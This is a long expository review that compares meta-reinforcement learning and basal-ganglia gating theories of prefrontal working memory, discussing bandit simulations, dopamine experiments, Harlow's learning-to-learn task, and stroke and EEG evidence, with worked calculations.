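The signal e is +1 after a win on the left or a failure on the right, since both favour the left arm, and −1 after a failure on the left or a win on the right. The rest of the network computes e from the last action and reward. It then chooses left if h is above 0, right if h is below 0, and either arm if h is 0. Two wins on the left take h from 0 to 1.10 to 2.20, which corresponds to beliefs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

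The weights stay fixed at 1 and 1.10, but the choices improve. The first choice is right 50 per cent of the time, the second 75 per cent, the fourth 84 per cent and the tenth 95 per cent. The unit's activity therefore carries out a learning algorithm. Slow training had to find the two weights, and the tasks determine what they should be. If the arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the second weight would be log 1.5, or about 0.41, and a single win would raise the belief only to 0.6.

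Networks with many units do something similar after training. In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 bandit episodes of 100 trials each, with new payoff probabilities in every episode. They then froze the weights and measured regret, the expected reward lost by choosing worse arms. With payoff probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, each wrong choice adds 0.5 to the regret. On new episodes with independent arms, the networks had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. The comparison slightly favours the networks because it averages the best five of 100 combinations of training settings, although Wang and colleagues chose those five on separate episodes. When the payoff probabilities of the two arms always added up to 1 during training, as in the worked example, the networks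 found the better arm faster, because each pull also gave information about the other arm.

The fast procedure can also make choices that simple reinforcement would discourage. Another 2016 task had eleven arms and five trials per episode. One arm gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1, and their positions changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm gave only between 0.1 and 1, but the amount indicated which arm gave 5. The network learned to choose the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other arms one by one until finding the best, then staying with it, would earn 11 on average.

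Jensen reproduced some of the bandit results and found that a trained network's average activity ended up in different regions for different payoff probabilities, as one would expect if the activity carried a belief. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made a stricter comparison by training LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which the best possible strategy is known. In a bandit with independent arms that either pay or do not, that strategy only needs to count the wins and failures on each arm. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the best strategy. Mikulik and colleagues could also translate the strategy's memory into the network's activity, and the reverse, and still get nearly the same outputs. This match between states is weaker evidence than the match in behaviour, because untrained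 networks often did as well on it. A random recurrent network already retains traces of its inputs, and a flexible translation can find the counts in them.

### Six experiments with the same kind of network

Wang and Kurth-Nelson then simulated six experiments on animals and people. For each experiment, they trained separate networks on tasks like the one the subjects had done. They looked only for qualitative effects that appeared reliably, and did not fit the model to the data.

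| Simulated experiment | Training episodes | Trials per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets that pay more often after a period of neglect | about 15,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Two arms in stable and volatile periods | 40,000 | 200 |
| Two cues whose values reverse | 100,000 | 5 |
| Two-step task | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harlow's pairs of objects | about 100,000 in each of 32 parallel copies | 6 |
| Safe and risky levers | 66,700 | 30 |

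The first simulation concerns the value signals in prefrontal cortex. Monkeys chose between two targets by looking at them, and each target gave juice with a probability that changed over time. In the simulated version, a target that the network had last chosen n trials ago gave a reward with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹, where p₀ is its base rate. If the base rates were 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer target would give a reward with probability 0.41 after four trials in which the player chose only the richer one. Sampling the poorer target occasionally therefore earns more reward, and the monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to what each target yielded. The network did the same, even with base rates that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had held back from training.

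Its units also encoded the same variables that Tsutsui and colleagues had found in neurons of the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex: the last choice, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of the options. The last choice and reward are inputs to the network, so their presence in its activity is unsurprising. The value signal is more informative because the network has to compute it from the history of the episode.

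### An inner learning rate that adapts

The second simulation concerns how fast people learn. Behrens and colleagues had people play a bandit task with stable and volatile periods. People gave more weight to recent outcomes in the volatile periods, as a Bayesian statistician would, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the frontal lobe, followed the volatility.

In the simulation, each test had a stable half of 100 trials, in which one arm gave a reward with a fixed probability of 0.25 or 0.75, and a volatile half, in which that probability jumped between 0.2 and 0.8 after every 25 trials. Either half could come first. Wang and Kurth-Nelson estimated the network's learning rate, α, by fitting the rule V ← V + α(r − V) to its choices in windows of ten trials. Like the human players, the network had a higher α in the volatile periods. These inner learning rates were orders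 of magnitude larger than the outer learning rate for the weights, which was 0.00005 during training and zero during the test. The activity of about 37 per cent of the units tracked the volatility. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the network learned more slowly, so these units helped to control its learning speed.

Earlier theories had added a special mechanism to adjust the learning rate, whereas this network learned to adjust it through the same training that produced the rest of its behaviour. However, the network had been trained on both levels of volatility, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson designed the training episodes so that adjusting the rate would increase reward. They justify this by noting that people also come to the laboratory with experience of stable and changeable situations. The network gave similar results when they used the less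 favourable assumptions of the original study.

### Dopamine signals that reflect inference

The third simulation addresses evidence that dopamine neurons respond to the structure of a task. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2010) trained monkeys to look at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the rewarded side switched without warning.

Suppose the left target has been worth 1 and the right target 0. Both are equally likely to appear, so the expected value just before a target appears is 0.5. The sides then swap, and the left target appears and gives nothing. A learner that stores a separate value for each target lowers only the left target's value. If the right target appears next, this learner's prediction error, leaving discounting aside, is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A learner that has worked out the reversal expects juice on the right, so its error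 is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The monkeys' dopamine neurons followed the second pattern. Their response to one target changed abruptly after an unexpected outcome with the other.

The prediction errors in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model did the same. V comes from the recurrent network, and after training, the network's activity at the start of a trial indicated which side was currently rewarded. A single unexpected outcome flipped that activity, which changed the value of both targets at once. So dopamine can train the prefrontal network and also reflect the network's inferences. However, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less to inferred values than to experienced ones, and the model did not reproduce this difference. In other monkeys, recordings from the lateral habenula, which helps control dopamine neurons, were closer to the model.

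### Model-based choices from model-free training

The fourth simulation uses the two-step task, which psychologists devised to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Each trial begins with a choice between two actions. The first leads to state S1 80 per cent of the time and to state S2 otherwise, and the second does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities have a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping on each trial.

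If an animal takes the first action, lands in S2 against the odds, and receives a reward, model-free learning makes it more likely to repeat the first action. But the reward suggests that S2 is now the good state, and the second action is more likely to lead there, so a learner that uses this knowledge switches. Rats and people often do, and so did the network, although a model-free rule had set all its weights. The network's prediction errors also closely matched those of an algorithm that planned with a correct model of the task (r² = 0.89). After Wang and Kurth-Nelson removed the part of the model-free errors that they shared with the model-based ones, the remainder explained almost none of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷).

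People in an earlier brain-imaging study by Daw and colleagues showed a mixture of model-free and model-based patterns, while the network was purely model-based. The theory therefore still has to explain where the model-free part comes from.

A learner could also switch after an unlikely transition without planning ahead, by inferring which of the two states is currently good and applying a habit that suits each case, much as the bandit player acts on its belief b. Wang and Kurth-Nelson could not rule this out for the two-step task, so they designed another. The network moved through 32 states with a fixed layout. The rewards were in different places each episode, and the network was shown where. It had five steps to process this information and five to move. There were over a billion possible arrangements, so the network could not have memorised a response to each. It came close to the best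 possible score and did better than an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward, which is good evidence that training with a model-free rule can produce some form of planning.

### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 Harry Harlow reported an experiment that gave rise to the phrase "learning to learn". He showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. After each choice, he shuffled their positions and let the monkey choose again. The same object covered the food for six trials, and then he replaced both objects with new ones.

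At first the monkeys needed many trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs of objects, they chose at random on the first trial and correctly on almost every later one. If the first object they chose had food under it, they stayed with it, and otherwise they switched. They could not have learned this as a preference for particular objects, since the objects kept changing.

For the fifth simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. They enlarged the network to 256 LSTM units and connected it to an image-processing network. It had to look at a central cross and then turn towards one of two pictures, receiving a reward of 1 for the right picture and −1 for the wrong one. It trained on 1,000 photographs and was tested on 1,000 others. Of 50 networks, 14 reached the highest level of performance, and their learning curves resembled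 those of Harlow's monkeys. With their weights frozen, these 14 networks learned each new pair from one trial.

To check whether the networks were using a simpler strategy that does not link a picture to its role, Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained networks on a version of the task in which the wrong picture was new on every trial. The results were the same.

The low success rate is a weakness, since 36 networks fell short and the learning curves leave them out. Besides learning to learn, the networks had to interpret photographs and keep the screen in view, and much of their early training went into these skills. Architecture also seems to matter, since in the 2016 study 43 per cent of networks with two stacked LSTM layers mastered a similar task, against 26 per cent with a single layer. Even the successful networks of 2018 needed thousands of episodes, while Harlow's published curves cover 312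 pairs of objects. Monkeys can already see and direct their gaze when they come to the laboratory, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they do not show that the model learns to learn as efficiently as a monkey.

### Dopamine as an input

Experiments that switch dopamine on or off seem to support the standard theory directly. Stopper and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered food made the rats choose that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no food made them choose it more. The usual explanation is that dopamine had changed the synapses behind those choices.

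In their sixth simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson show that the same behaviour can arise without any change in weights. They divided the model into an actor and a critic, each with 48 LSTM units, and gave the actor the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. The safe lever always gave a reward of 1. The risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of 0.125 in some episodes and 0.5 in others, so its average reward was 0.5 or 2. Each episode began with five forced pulls of each lever, followed by 20 free choices.

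After training, they froze the weights and altered the actor's input. To imitate blocking dopamine, they subtracted 4 from the prediction error when the risky lever gave a reward, or 1 when the network chose the safe lever. To imitate triggering dopamine release, they added 1 when the risky lever failed. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats'. It used the altered signal as information about how well its choices were turning out.

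Dopamine would then have two roles, slowly changing weights and quickly signalling reward to the prefrontal network. A modified network that received the reward prediction error instead of the reward behaved much like the original in the other five simulations. The rats' synapses may still have changed, but a change in behaviour soon after a change in dopamine is not enough to show that learning took place in the synapses.

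### Two predictions

Wang and Kurth-Nelson make two predictions about tasks in which animals use the structure of the problem. If dopamine must train the prefrontal network before the network can do model-based learning, then disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training should prevent or impair model-based behaviour in tasks such as the two-step task and Harlow's task. If dopamine neurons' information about the task comes from the prefrontal network, then damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex or the connected parts of the striatum should remove the model-based part of the dopamine signal.

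The second prediction already had some support. In 2011, Takahashi and colleagues reported that expectation-related changes in dopamine firing depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region above the eyes. The theory also implies that a trained animal could adapt within a session without new changes in its prefrontal synapses. Hattori and colleagues tested this in 2023.

### Learning, or recognising the task?

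Only two situations are possible in the worked bandit. The player starts with the right response to each, and the outcomes only show which situation it is in. One could object that this is recognition and that the network did all its learning during training. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) describes the process this way, as working out a task's identity from observations. The networks in that study learned better when they received information about the task's identity during training, as one would expect if identifying the task is much of the problem.

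Several of the simulations can be described in the same way. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note that the reversal and two-step tasks alternate between two versions that could each become familiar, and they present Harlow's task as the one that requires learning in the fullest sense. Even in that task, the network sees new pictures but can rely on the familiar rule that exactly one of them is rewarded.

Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, replies that in reinforcement learning there is little distinction between the fastest form of learning and inference about a hidden state. A small calculation supports her. Suppose an arm could pay with any probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. After n pulls and s wins, Bayes' rule puts the expected payoff at V = (s + 1)/(n + 2). The next outcome r changes it to

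V ← V + (r − V)/(n + 3)

This is the familiar prediction-error rule, with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 as evidence accumulates. A player who uses it is both inferring which of infinitely many bandits it faces and learning the value of an arm in the ordinary sense, so whether to call this inference or learning is largely a choice of words.

The objection is still right that fast learning works only within the range of tasks that training has prepared the network for. If both arms in the worked example paid out with probability 0.9, a player who won on the left at the start would usually keep winning there and become almost certain that the right arm was poor, without ever trying it. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in 2016. Networks trained on arms whose payoff probabilities added up to 1 did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent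 arms. However, networks trained only on probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, or of 0.25 and 0.75, also did well when the probabilities could take any values that added up to 1. The networks could therefore handle new values, but they would have needed further training of their weights to learn a new relation between the arms.

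## What the accounts share and which predictions separate them

Both accounts can explain why Harlow's trained monkeys pick the right object from the second trial onwards. On the gating account, they have learned to store which object covered the food. On the meta-RL account, their prefrontal activity has come to work as a learning algorithm. These could be two descriptions of one process, because the models share much of their mechanism and many of the obvious experiments would give the same result under either.

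### A shared circuit

Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory includes the striatum in the prefrontal network, and they describe the gating view of the striatum as the prevalent one. But most of their simulations represent the whole network with a single set of LSTM units, so no unit corresponds to a striatal cell. They recommend a version with a more detailed circuit and ask whether particular kinds of gate would bring the model closer to real learning curves and neural recordings.

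To support its claim that recurrence is enough, "Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" cites other groups' models of reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex, which use recurrent networks without gates. But all six of its own simulations used gated units, so their results do not test the claim.

Hazy and colleagues recount that the LSTM unit that inspired PBWM had only input and output gates in its original 1997 design. Researchers added the maintenance gate in 2000 because cells that received continuous input filled up and could not clear themselves. The original design also allowed several memory cells to share one set of gates, which would have resembled a stripe, but engineers have rarely if ever used this option.

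Some researchers treat the two theories as versions of one idea. *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (2021) cites O'Reilly and Frank's model and Wang and colleagues' model as proposals that a learner picks up the structure of a task by learning to gate working memory. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) suggests a closer link, in which the basal ganglia help determine when and how the cortex learns. Gating would then shape the prefrontal network during training as well as control it afterwards.

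### Three things called a gate

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers using "gate" to mean a multiplying factor, a chosen action or an address.

In an LSTM, a gate is a factor between 0 and 1 that scales a signal. The training algorithm can calculate how opening a gate slightly more would have changed the result, and adjust the weights accordingly. The gates also scale the error signals used for these adjustments, so a closed gate protects the weights into and out of a memory cell from change.

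The 2021 navigation model is a simple example of gating as a chosen action. It has two gating neurons, one for updating memory and one for maintaining it. A softmax rule turns their activity into probabilities, which the model uses to pick one of the two actions, and the prediction error strengthens or weakens that choice.

Suppose a memory store holds 0 and the new item is 1. An LSTM gate set to 0.3, with its maintenance gate at 0.7, leaves 0.3 in memory. A gating action taken with probability 0.3 leaves 1 on about three trials in ten and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.3 over many trials, but on any single trial the gating action stores either the whole item or none of it.

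A gate can also control the address where an item is stored and later read. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) defines gating as control over whether to keep new information, at which address to put it, and from which address to recall it. But a network can use addresses without gating actions. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each stored item carries a vector called a key, and a later step matches a query against the keys to set a weight on each item. The network then reads a weighted sum of the items without selecting any action.

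Models can combine these meanings of gating. In follow-up experiments for *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025), a small policy network uses the state of a simulated prefrontal cortex to compute a number that multiplies whatever the model retrieves from long-term memory. This is meant to suppress memories that would hurt performance, for example in an unfamiliar maze. The researchers describe the mechanism as an imitation of the basal ganglia, although a multiplier is closer to an LSTM gate than to a choice between opening and closing.

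The gating account needs both gating actions and addresses. Its proponents also accept a multiplying factor, but only a coarse one that many cells share. Hazy and colleagues estimate that each output neuron of the human basal ganglia would have to serve roughly 7,000 cortical cells, or about 100 narrow columns of them.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson use multiplying factors but consider them inessential. Their theory allows for gating actions and addresses but does not require them. The two accounts directly conflict only over whether fast learning requires these specialised structures.

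### Predictions side by side

| Manipulation or measurement | Gating account | Meta-RL account | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block lasting synaptic change in prefrontal cortex after training | The learned gating policy still works | The learned algorithm still runs | No |
| Silence the striatum as an item arrives | The new item does not enter memory and the old one stays | Some impairment, of no specified kind | Yes, in the type of error |
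| Silence the striatum during the delay | PBWM: the item survives. Some other gating models: it fades | Some impairment, of no specified kind | Only for some gating models |
| Disrupt phasic dopamine during training | The animal does not learn when to open gates | The network does not develop a fast algorithm | No |
| Disrupt phasic dopamine after training | Little change in a learned policy at first | Little change, unless dopamine is how reward reaches the network | Only if dopamine is an input |
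| Present a new item in a familiar role | Success, if memory has role addresses | Success, if training varied the items enough | In how much variety training needs |
| Record prefrontal activity as memory changes | A whole stripe switches at once, then holds steady | Any pattern that earns reward, sudden or gradual | Yes, but weakly |
| Damage prefrontal cortex and record dopamine | Dopamine no longer reflects the contents of memory | Dopamine no longer reflects inferences about the task | Hardly |

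### Why blocking plasticity does not separate them

Both meta-RL and the gating account predict that a trained animal can go on learning when its prefrontal synapses can no longer change. In the gating account, once the Go weight for a symbol exceeds the NoGo weight, the gate opens for that symbol even without further plasticity. What the animal stores still changes from trial to trial, so its behaviour can still adapt. Continued adaptation would count against a theory in which every new adaptation needs a new change in prefrontal synapses, but neither account requires this for a practised task.

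Blocking plasticity during training is more informative, provided the block affects only the cortex. PBWM learns its gating policy in the striatum, so that policy could still develop, although the cortex might represent the items less well. In meta-RL, the connections within the cortex are a main target of training, but Wang and Kurth-Nelson also let dopamine train the striatal connections, so some learning to learn could survive the block.

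How well an animal adapts with its synapses fixed does not settle which account is correct. The following calculation for the bandit with payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25 shows why. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the published models.

Suppose the gates admit only the last choice and its outcome, and the animal repeats a choice that won and changes after one that failed. Psychologists call this rule win-stay, lose-shift. Let g be the probability that the animal chooses the better arm on one trial. It will choose that arm on the next trial if it was there and won, or if it was on the poorer arm and failed:

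g′ = 0.75g + 0.75(1 − g) = 0.75

From the second trial onwards, the animal chooses the better arm 75 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Random choice gives 0.5 and always choosing the better arm gives 0.75, so the rule achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice without any change in weights.

A win-stay, lose-shift rule never gets beyond 62.5 per cent, because even after ten wins in a row on the left, a single failure sends the animal to the right. No other fixed rule that uses only the last choice and outcome does better in the long run.

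The limit comes from what enters the store, and a gated store can escape it. Take the signal e from the earlier example of a single recurrent unit, +1 for evidence in favour of the left arm and −1 for the right. If the gate opens on every trial and the input is the store's old content plus e, the gating equation becomes

m(t) = G(t) · (m(t − 1) + e(t)) + (1 − G(t)) · m(t − 1), with G(t) = 1

and m is a running total of the evidence. An animal that goes left when m is positive, right when it is negative and either way at 0 makes the same choices as that recurrent unit. It does no better than win-stay, lose-shift on the second and third trials, but by the tenth it earns about 72.6 per cent.

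Five stored values, from −2 to +2, would be enough for this, and one stripe could hold them as five learned patterns. If the stored value stays at −2 or +2 when an update would take it out of range, the animal still chooses the better arm 93 per cent of the time in the long run and is rewarded on about 71.5 per cent of trials.

A result above 62.5 per cent would therefore rule out a memory that holds only the last outcome, but it would not rule out gating. The gating account has more difficulty explaining what adds e to the old total. Soni and Frank's chunking network already has a layer that combines a new colour with those in memory, but reward taught the network only when to use that layer. To solve the bandit, the model would also have to learn the addition or start with it built in.

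### When the striatum matters

The timing of striatal involvement offers a better test. In PBWM, the gate opens briefly to let an item in and then closes. Suppose a person doing the 1-2-AX task has stored a 1, and an experimenter briefly silences the relevant part of the striatum just as a 2 appears. The stripe would keep the 1, so if an A and then an X followed, the person would press the right-hand key as if the 2 had never appeared. Silencing the same cells between symbols should not impair performance.

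A general loss of accuracy would be much less informative than that particular mistake, because in the meta-RL account, disturbing the striatum at any moment might impair performance.

Other gating models differ from PBWM on what happens during the delay, as Hazy and colleagues describe in their review. In Peter Dominey and Michael Arbib's model of eye movements from the 1990s, the gate stays open throughout the delay, because the thalamus and cortex can sustain each other's activity only while the basal ganglia stop inhibiting the thalamus. Silencing the striatum halfway through the delay would therefore erase the item. FROST, a model that Gregory Ashby and colleagues published in 2005, predicts almost the reverse of PBWM. The cortex begins to store the item on its own, and the striatum then helps to keep it active, so silencing the striatum would do harm during the delay but not at the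 start. Ashby and colleagues based this on recordings of striatal cells that began their sustained firing only after the stimulus had gone.

In a 2006 model by Aaron Gruber and colleagues, low-level, sustained striatal activity keeps a remembered position from drifting, and silencing that activity would make recall less precise without abolishing it. In TELOS, a 2004 model by Joshua Brown, Daniel Bullock and Stephen Grossberg, the basal ganglia contribute only to releasing the response. Hazy and colleagues think it most likely that the basal ganglia contribute in several of these ways, sending a brief signal at the start and a sustained one during the delay.

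The experiment therefore tests the gating account more severely than meta-RL. If silencing the striatum never affected what memory stores or releases, that would be strong evidence against the gating account. It would be only weak evidence against meta-RL, since Wang and Kurth-Nelson require only that the network be recurrent. If silencing produced exactly the errors that PBWM predicts, the result would be compatible with meta-RL, but meta-RL would not have predicted it.

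### Dopamine before and after training

Disrupting dopamine bursts during training should impair performance under either account, because both use the prediction error to train the system. After training, the accounts make different predictions only if dopamine itself carries reward information to the prefrontal network, as in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's sixth simulation. In that case, the meta-reinforcement learning account predicts that an artificially triggered burst would change an animal's later choices through neural activity alone, even if a drug had blocked lasting synaptic change in both the striatum and the cortex.

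Combining the two manipulations would be more informative than either alone, but would still leave some doubt. A dopamine burst also excites Go cells and inhibits NoGo cells as it arrives, so it might open a gate and store whichever lever the animal had just pressed, which could also affect later choices.

Damage to prefrontal cortex separates the accounts even less. Wang and Kurth-Nelson predict that it would remove task knowledge from the dopamine signal, but the same loss would follow from the 2006 version of PBWM, because its critic also receives prefrontal activity as input. If a stripe stores which side is currently rewarded, damage to that stripe would remove this information from the signal.

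### New items and sudden switches

Role addresses should let an animal use a familiar item in a role that item has never had. Kriete and colleagues' pointer network could do this with words. A recurrent network without addresses may also do it if its training was varied enough, much as Wang and Kurth-Nelson's successful networks could handle new photographs in Harlow's task. A fair comparison would have to give both kinds of network the same training and withhold particular items from particular roles, because success on new items alone would not be enough.

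Hazy and colleagues expect a system with separate stores to generalize better to new stimuli. They argue that a network whose neurons each respond to a complex mixture of features can solve many tasks but generalizes less well. But having separate stores does not guarantee that the rule for using them will transfer. According to the 2021 navigation study, nobody had determined whether a slowly learned gating rule of the kind it used generalizes to new conditions.

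Recordings of prefrontal activity might show whether memory changes in jumps or gradually. In Botvinick and Plaut's network for repeating lists, the change is gradual. Just after the network takes in an item, its pattern turns almost at right angles to the output weights, so the item has little effect on the response. Over the following steps the pattern turns back, lining up with those weights when the item is due for recall. A PBWM stripe would instead keep the item in a steady pattern while an output gate controlled its release.

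The contrast is weaker in practice. A recurrent network can also learn to switch suddenly, and in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's reversal simulation one unexpected outcome flipped the network's activity. Sudden jumps can also look gradual when averaged across trials, because they happen at slightly different times on each trial. Hazy and colleagues add that much of the evidence for steady firing comes from older recordings of single cells, while the evidence for changing activity comes mostly from newer recordings of whole populations. They suggest that steady firing may be more common early in learning, when a task needs deliberate control, and changing patterns more common after long practice. If so, recordings from the same animal could seem to support different accounts depending on when in training they were made.

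### Two levels of description

The two accounts may describe the same system at different levels, since so few experiments separate them. On this reading, meta-RL explains what training on many related tasks produces, which is a fast learning algorithm that runs in neural activity. The gating account explains how the circuit carries out that algorithm, by controlling what enters and leaves each store. For example, the running total in the bandit is a learning algorithm, and a gated stripe could hold it.

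Hazy and colleagues' division of labour, in which gated circuits handle deliberate control and ungated networks handle practised routines, offers a different way to reconcile the accounts. They call these the outer and inner loops of behaviour, whereas in meta-RL the outer loop is the slow change of weights and the inner loop is the fast learning in activity. Both of Hazy and colleagues' loops control behaviour at a given moment, so their proposal is not the compatibilist reading.

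The compatibilist reading can accommodate almost any result, which is its weakness. If gating is simply how the brain implements a learned algorithm, evidence for or against striatal gates does not bear on whether meta-RL is correct. The reading also assumes that the circuit can implement whatever algorithm the tasks require, which coarse gates and a single reward signal may prevent. Soni and Frank's networks had trouble with eight stripes even when they only had to store colours and read them back, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks had the advantage of backpropagation.

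The simulation that Wang and Kurth-Nelson recommended would help settle this if the detailed circuit also had to learn from signals the brain could plausibly supply. PBWM could train on thousands of bandits with only reward as feedback, then be tested on new ones with its weights frozen. If it earned close to 72 per cent by the tenth trial, the two accounts could describe one system. If it stayed near 62.5 per cent however long it trained, PBWM's gates and learning rule would be too limited to produce even this simple algorithm.

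## Does the striatum select what is stored? Evidence from brains

Even if PBWM learned the bandit task perfectly, that would show only that striatal gates could solve it. Experiments on people and animals are needed to show whether the brain uses such gates. Much of the evidence shows that the striatum matters for working memory, but both accounts predict this, since Wang and Kurth-Nelson's recurrent network includes the striatum. The gating account makes the more specific claim that the striatum controls whether an item is stored when it arrives, without changing the other stored items. Evidence for that claim has to come from errors of a particular kind or at a particular time.

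### Strokes that let distractors in

Baier, Karnath and colleagues (2010), in *Keeping Memory Clear and Stable*, divided brain images of stroke patients into small cubes and looked for places where damage was associated with poor memory. Patients with damage to the left basal ganglia, particularly the putamen, which is part of the striatum, let irrelevant information into working memory. Patients with damage to the right prefrontal cortex had trouble holding more than a few items. Baier and colleagues conclude that the basal ganglia control what enters working memory and the prefrontal cortex holds it there.

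Such damage should also impair a recurrent network that includes the striatum, but the meta-RL account does not predict that the patients should fail at filtering in particular. The result therefore somewhat favours gating. However, the comparison is between the left basal ganglia and the right prefrontal cortex, and PBWM does not explain why gating and storage should be in opposite hemispheres.

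The patients' errors also conflict with the simplest version of PBWM. In that model, the output nuclei inhibit the thalamus at rest, so the gate stays shut until Go cells open it. A stroke in the putamen kills both Go and NoGo cells, so the gates that depended on them should stay shut, and the patient should fail to store new items, relevant or not. Instead, the patients let in distractors, as would be expected after losing only the NoGo cells. The finding fits better with a circuit in which items can reach the prefrontal cortex by another route and the basal ganglia keep some of them out.

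Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, produces a pattern closer to the model's. Chatham and Badre (*Multiple gates on working memory*, 2015) point out that these patients update working memory poorly but resist distraction unusually well. Both effects follow if dopamine excites Go cells and inhibits NoGo cells, since losing it should keep the gates shut more often. A general weakening of a recurrent network would not obviously improve resistance to distraction. But the disease also lowers dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so the change may not come from the striatum.

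Chatham and Badre also cite a finding that updating improved after a dose of haloperidol, a drug that blocks D2 receptors, and interpret it as a shift towards Go. But blocking the D2 receptors on NoGo cells should let those cells fire more, which would shift the balance towards NoGo. Their interpretation therefore holds only if the drug acts mainly on the D2 receptors through which dopamine neurons limit their own dopamine release.

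In *Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia control access to working memory*, McNab and Klingberg (2008) used brain imaging and found that activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia rose before people filtered out irrelevant items. Activity in the globus pallidus predicted how well a person kept irrelevant items out of memory. One part of the pallidum is an output nucleus that inhibits the thalamus, so more activity there could mean that a gate is being held shut. But any network that predicts distractors might change its state in advance, so the timing does not distinguish a gate from other mechanisms.

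McNab and Klingberg also located the store in the parietal cortex, whereas PBWM's stripes are prefrontal. The basal ganglia might also filter items before they reach any memory store. Soni and Frank cite a 2019 study in which Nakajima, Schmitt and Halassa traced the filtering of sensory signals through a pathway from the basal ganglia to the thalamus. If the distraction in Baier and colleagues' patients began in that pathway, it would show little about how the prefrontal cortex updates its contents.

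### Three kinds of switch

PBWM assumes that gating memory and gating movement rely on the same machinery. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank tested this in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* (2021), using a task that makes separate demands on each gate. In the reference-back-2 task, a person sees a letter (X or O) or a symbol (% or #) in a coloured frame and decides whether it matches the last item of the same category that appeared in, say, a red frame. The person must also replace the old item with the new one if the frame is red, but not if it is blue.

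Suppose the person is holding O and %. An X in a red frame calls for "different", and X then replaces O while % stays. The same X in a blue frame also calls for "different", but O stays. From one trial to the next, the demand on the input gate (keep or replace), the category the person must read from memory, and the response can each change. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank recorded electrical activity at the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) while 32 young adults each did 1,080 trials. They analysed data from 30 participants because technical problems affected the other two.

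People responded more slowly after each kind of change. The effect was largest for the input gate (partial η² = 0.78, a measure of how much of the otherwise unexplained variation an effect accounts for), followed by a change of category (0.65) and a change of response (0.16). When two things changed at once, the delay was shorter than the sum of the separate delays, which suggests that the processes overlap, since the delays of strictly serial processes would add up. The EEG results also suggested overlap. Each kind of change had its own pattern on the scalp, and the patterns appeared in the order input, output, response, but all three were present between 410 and 470 milliseconds after the stimulus.

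To find out why responses slowed, Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank fitted the drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The distance between the boundaries is the threshold a, and the average speed of accumulation is the drift rate v. If accumulation starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(av))

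mean decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(av / 2)

With a = 2 and v = 1, decisions take 0.76 seconds on average and 12 per cent are wrong. Raising a to 2.2 lengthens decisions to 0.88 seconds but reduces errors to 10 per cent. Lowering v to 0.7 with a still at 2 lengthens decisions to 0.86 seconds and increases errors to 20 per cent. Error rates can therefore help distinguish the two causes of slowing.

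In the experiment, a change at any of the gates raised the decision threshold. PBWM and its extensions predict this, because conflict in the prefrontal cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus, which holds back all responses until the conflict is resolved. The drift rate also fell when people had to update memory or change category, so caution explains only part of the delays.

A recurrent network would probably show delays too. It starts each trial with the activity left over from the last one, and that activity must change more when the task has changed. A single shift in the network's state could also make two changes at once, so the delays would overlap. The rise in threshold is better evidence for the gating account, because its proponents predicted it from a circuit, whereas the networks in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations act at every step and have no comparable threshold.

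The EEG also showed a possible sign of output gating. After a change of category, the patterns for letters and symbols became more distinct, and on trials that required updating this lasted from about 180 to 450 milliseconds. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank interpret this as the output gate strengthening the item that the person needs. However, the item on the screen always belonged to the same category as the item needed from memory, so the effect might come from vision instead. The researchers left out exact repetitions of a stimulus, but seeing several letters in a row might still weaken the visual response to letters in general. They also tried to track individual stimuli, but succeeded only with the O.

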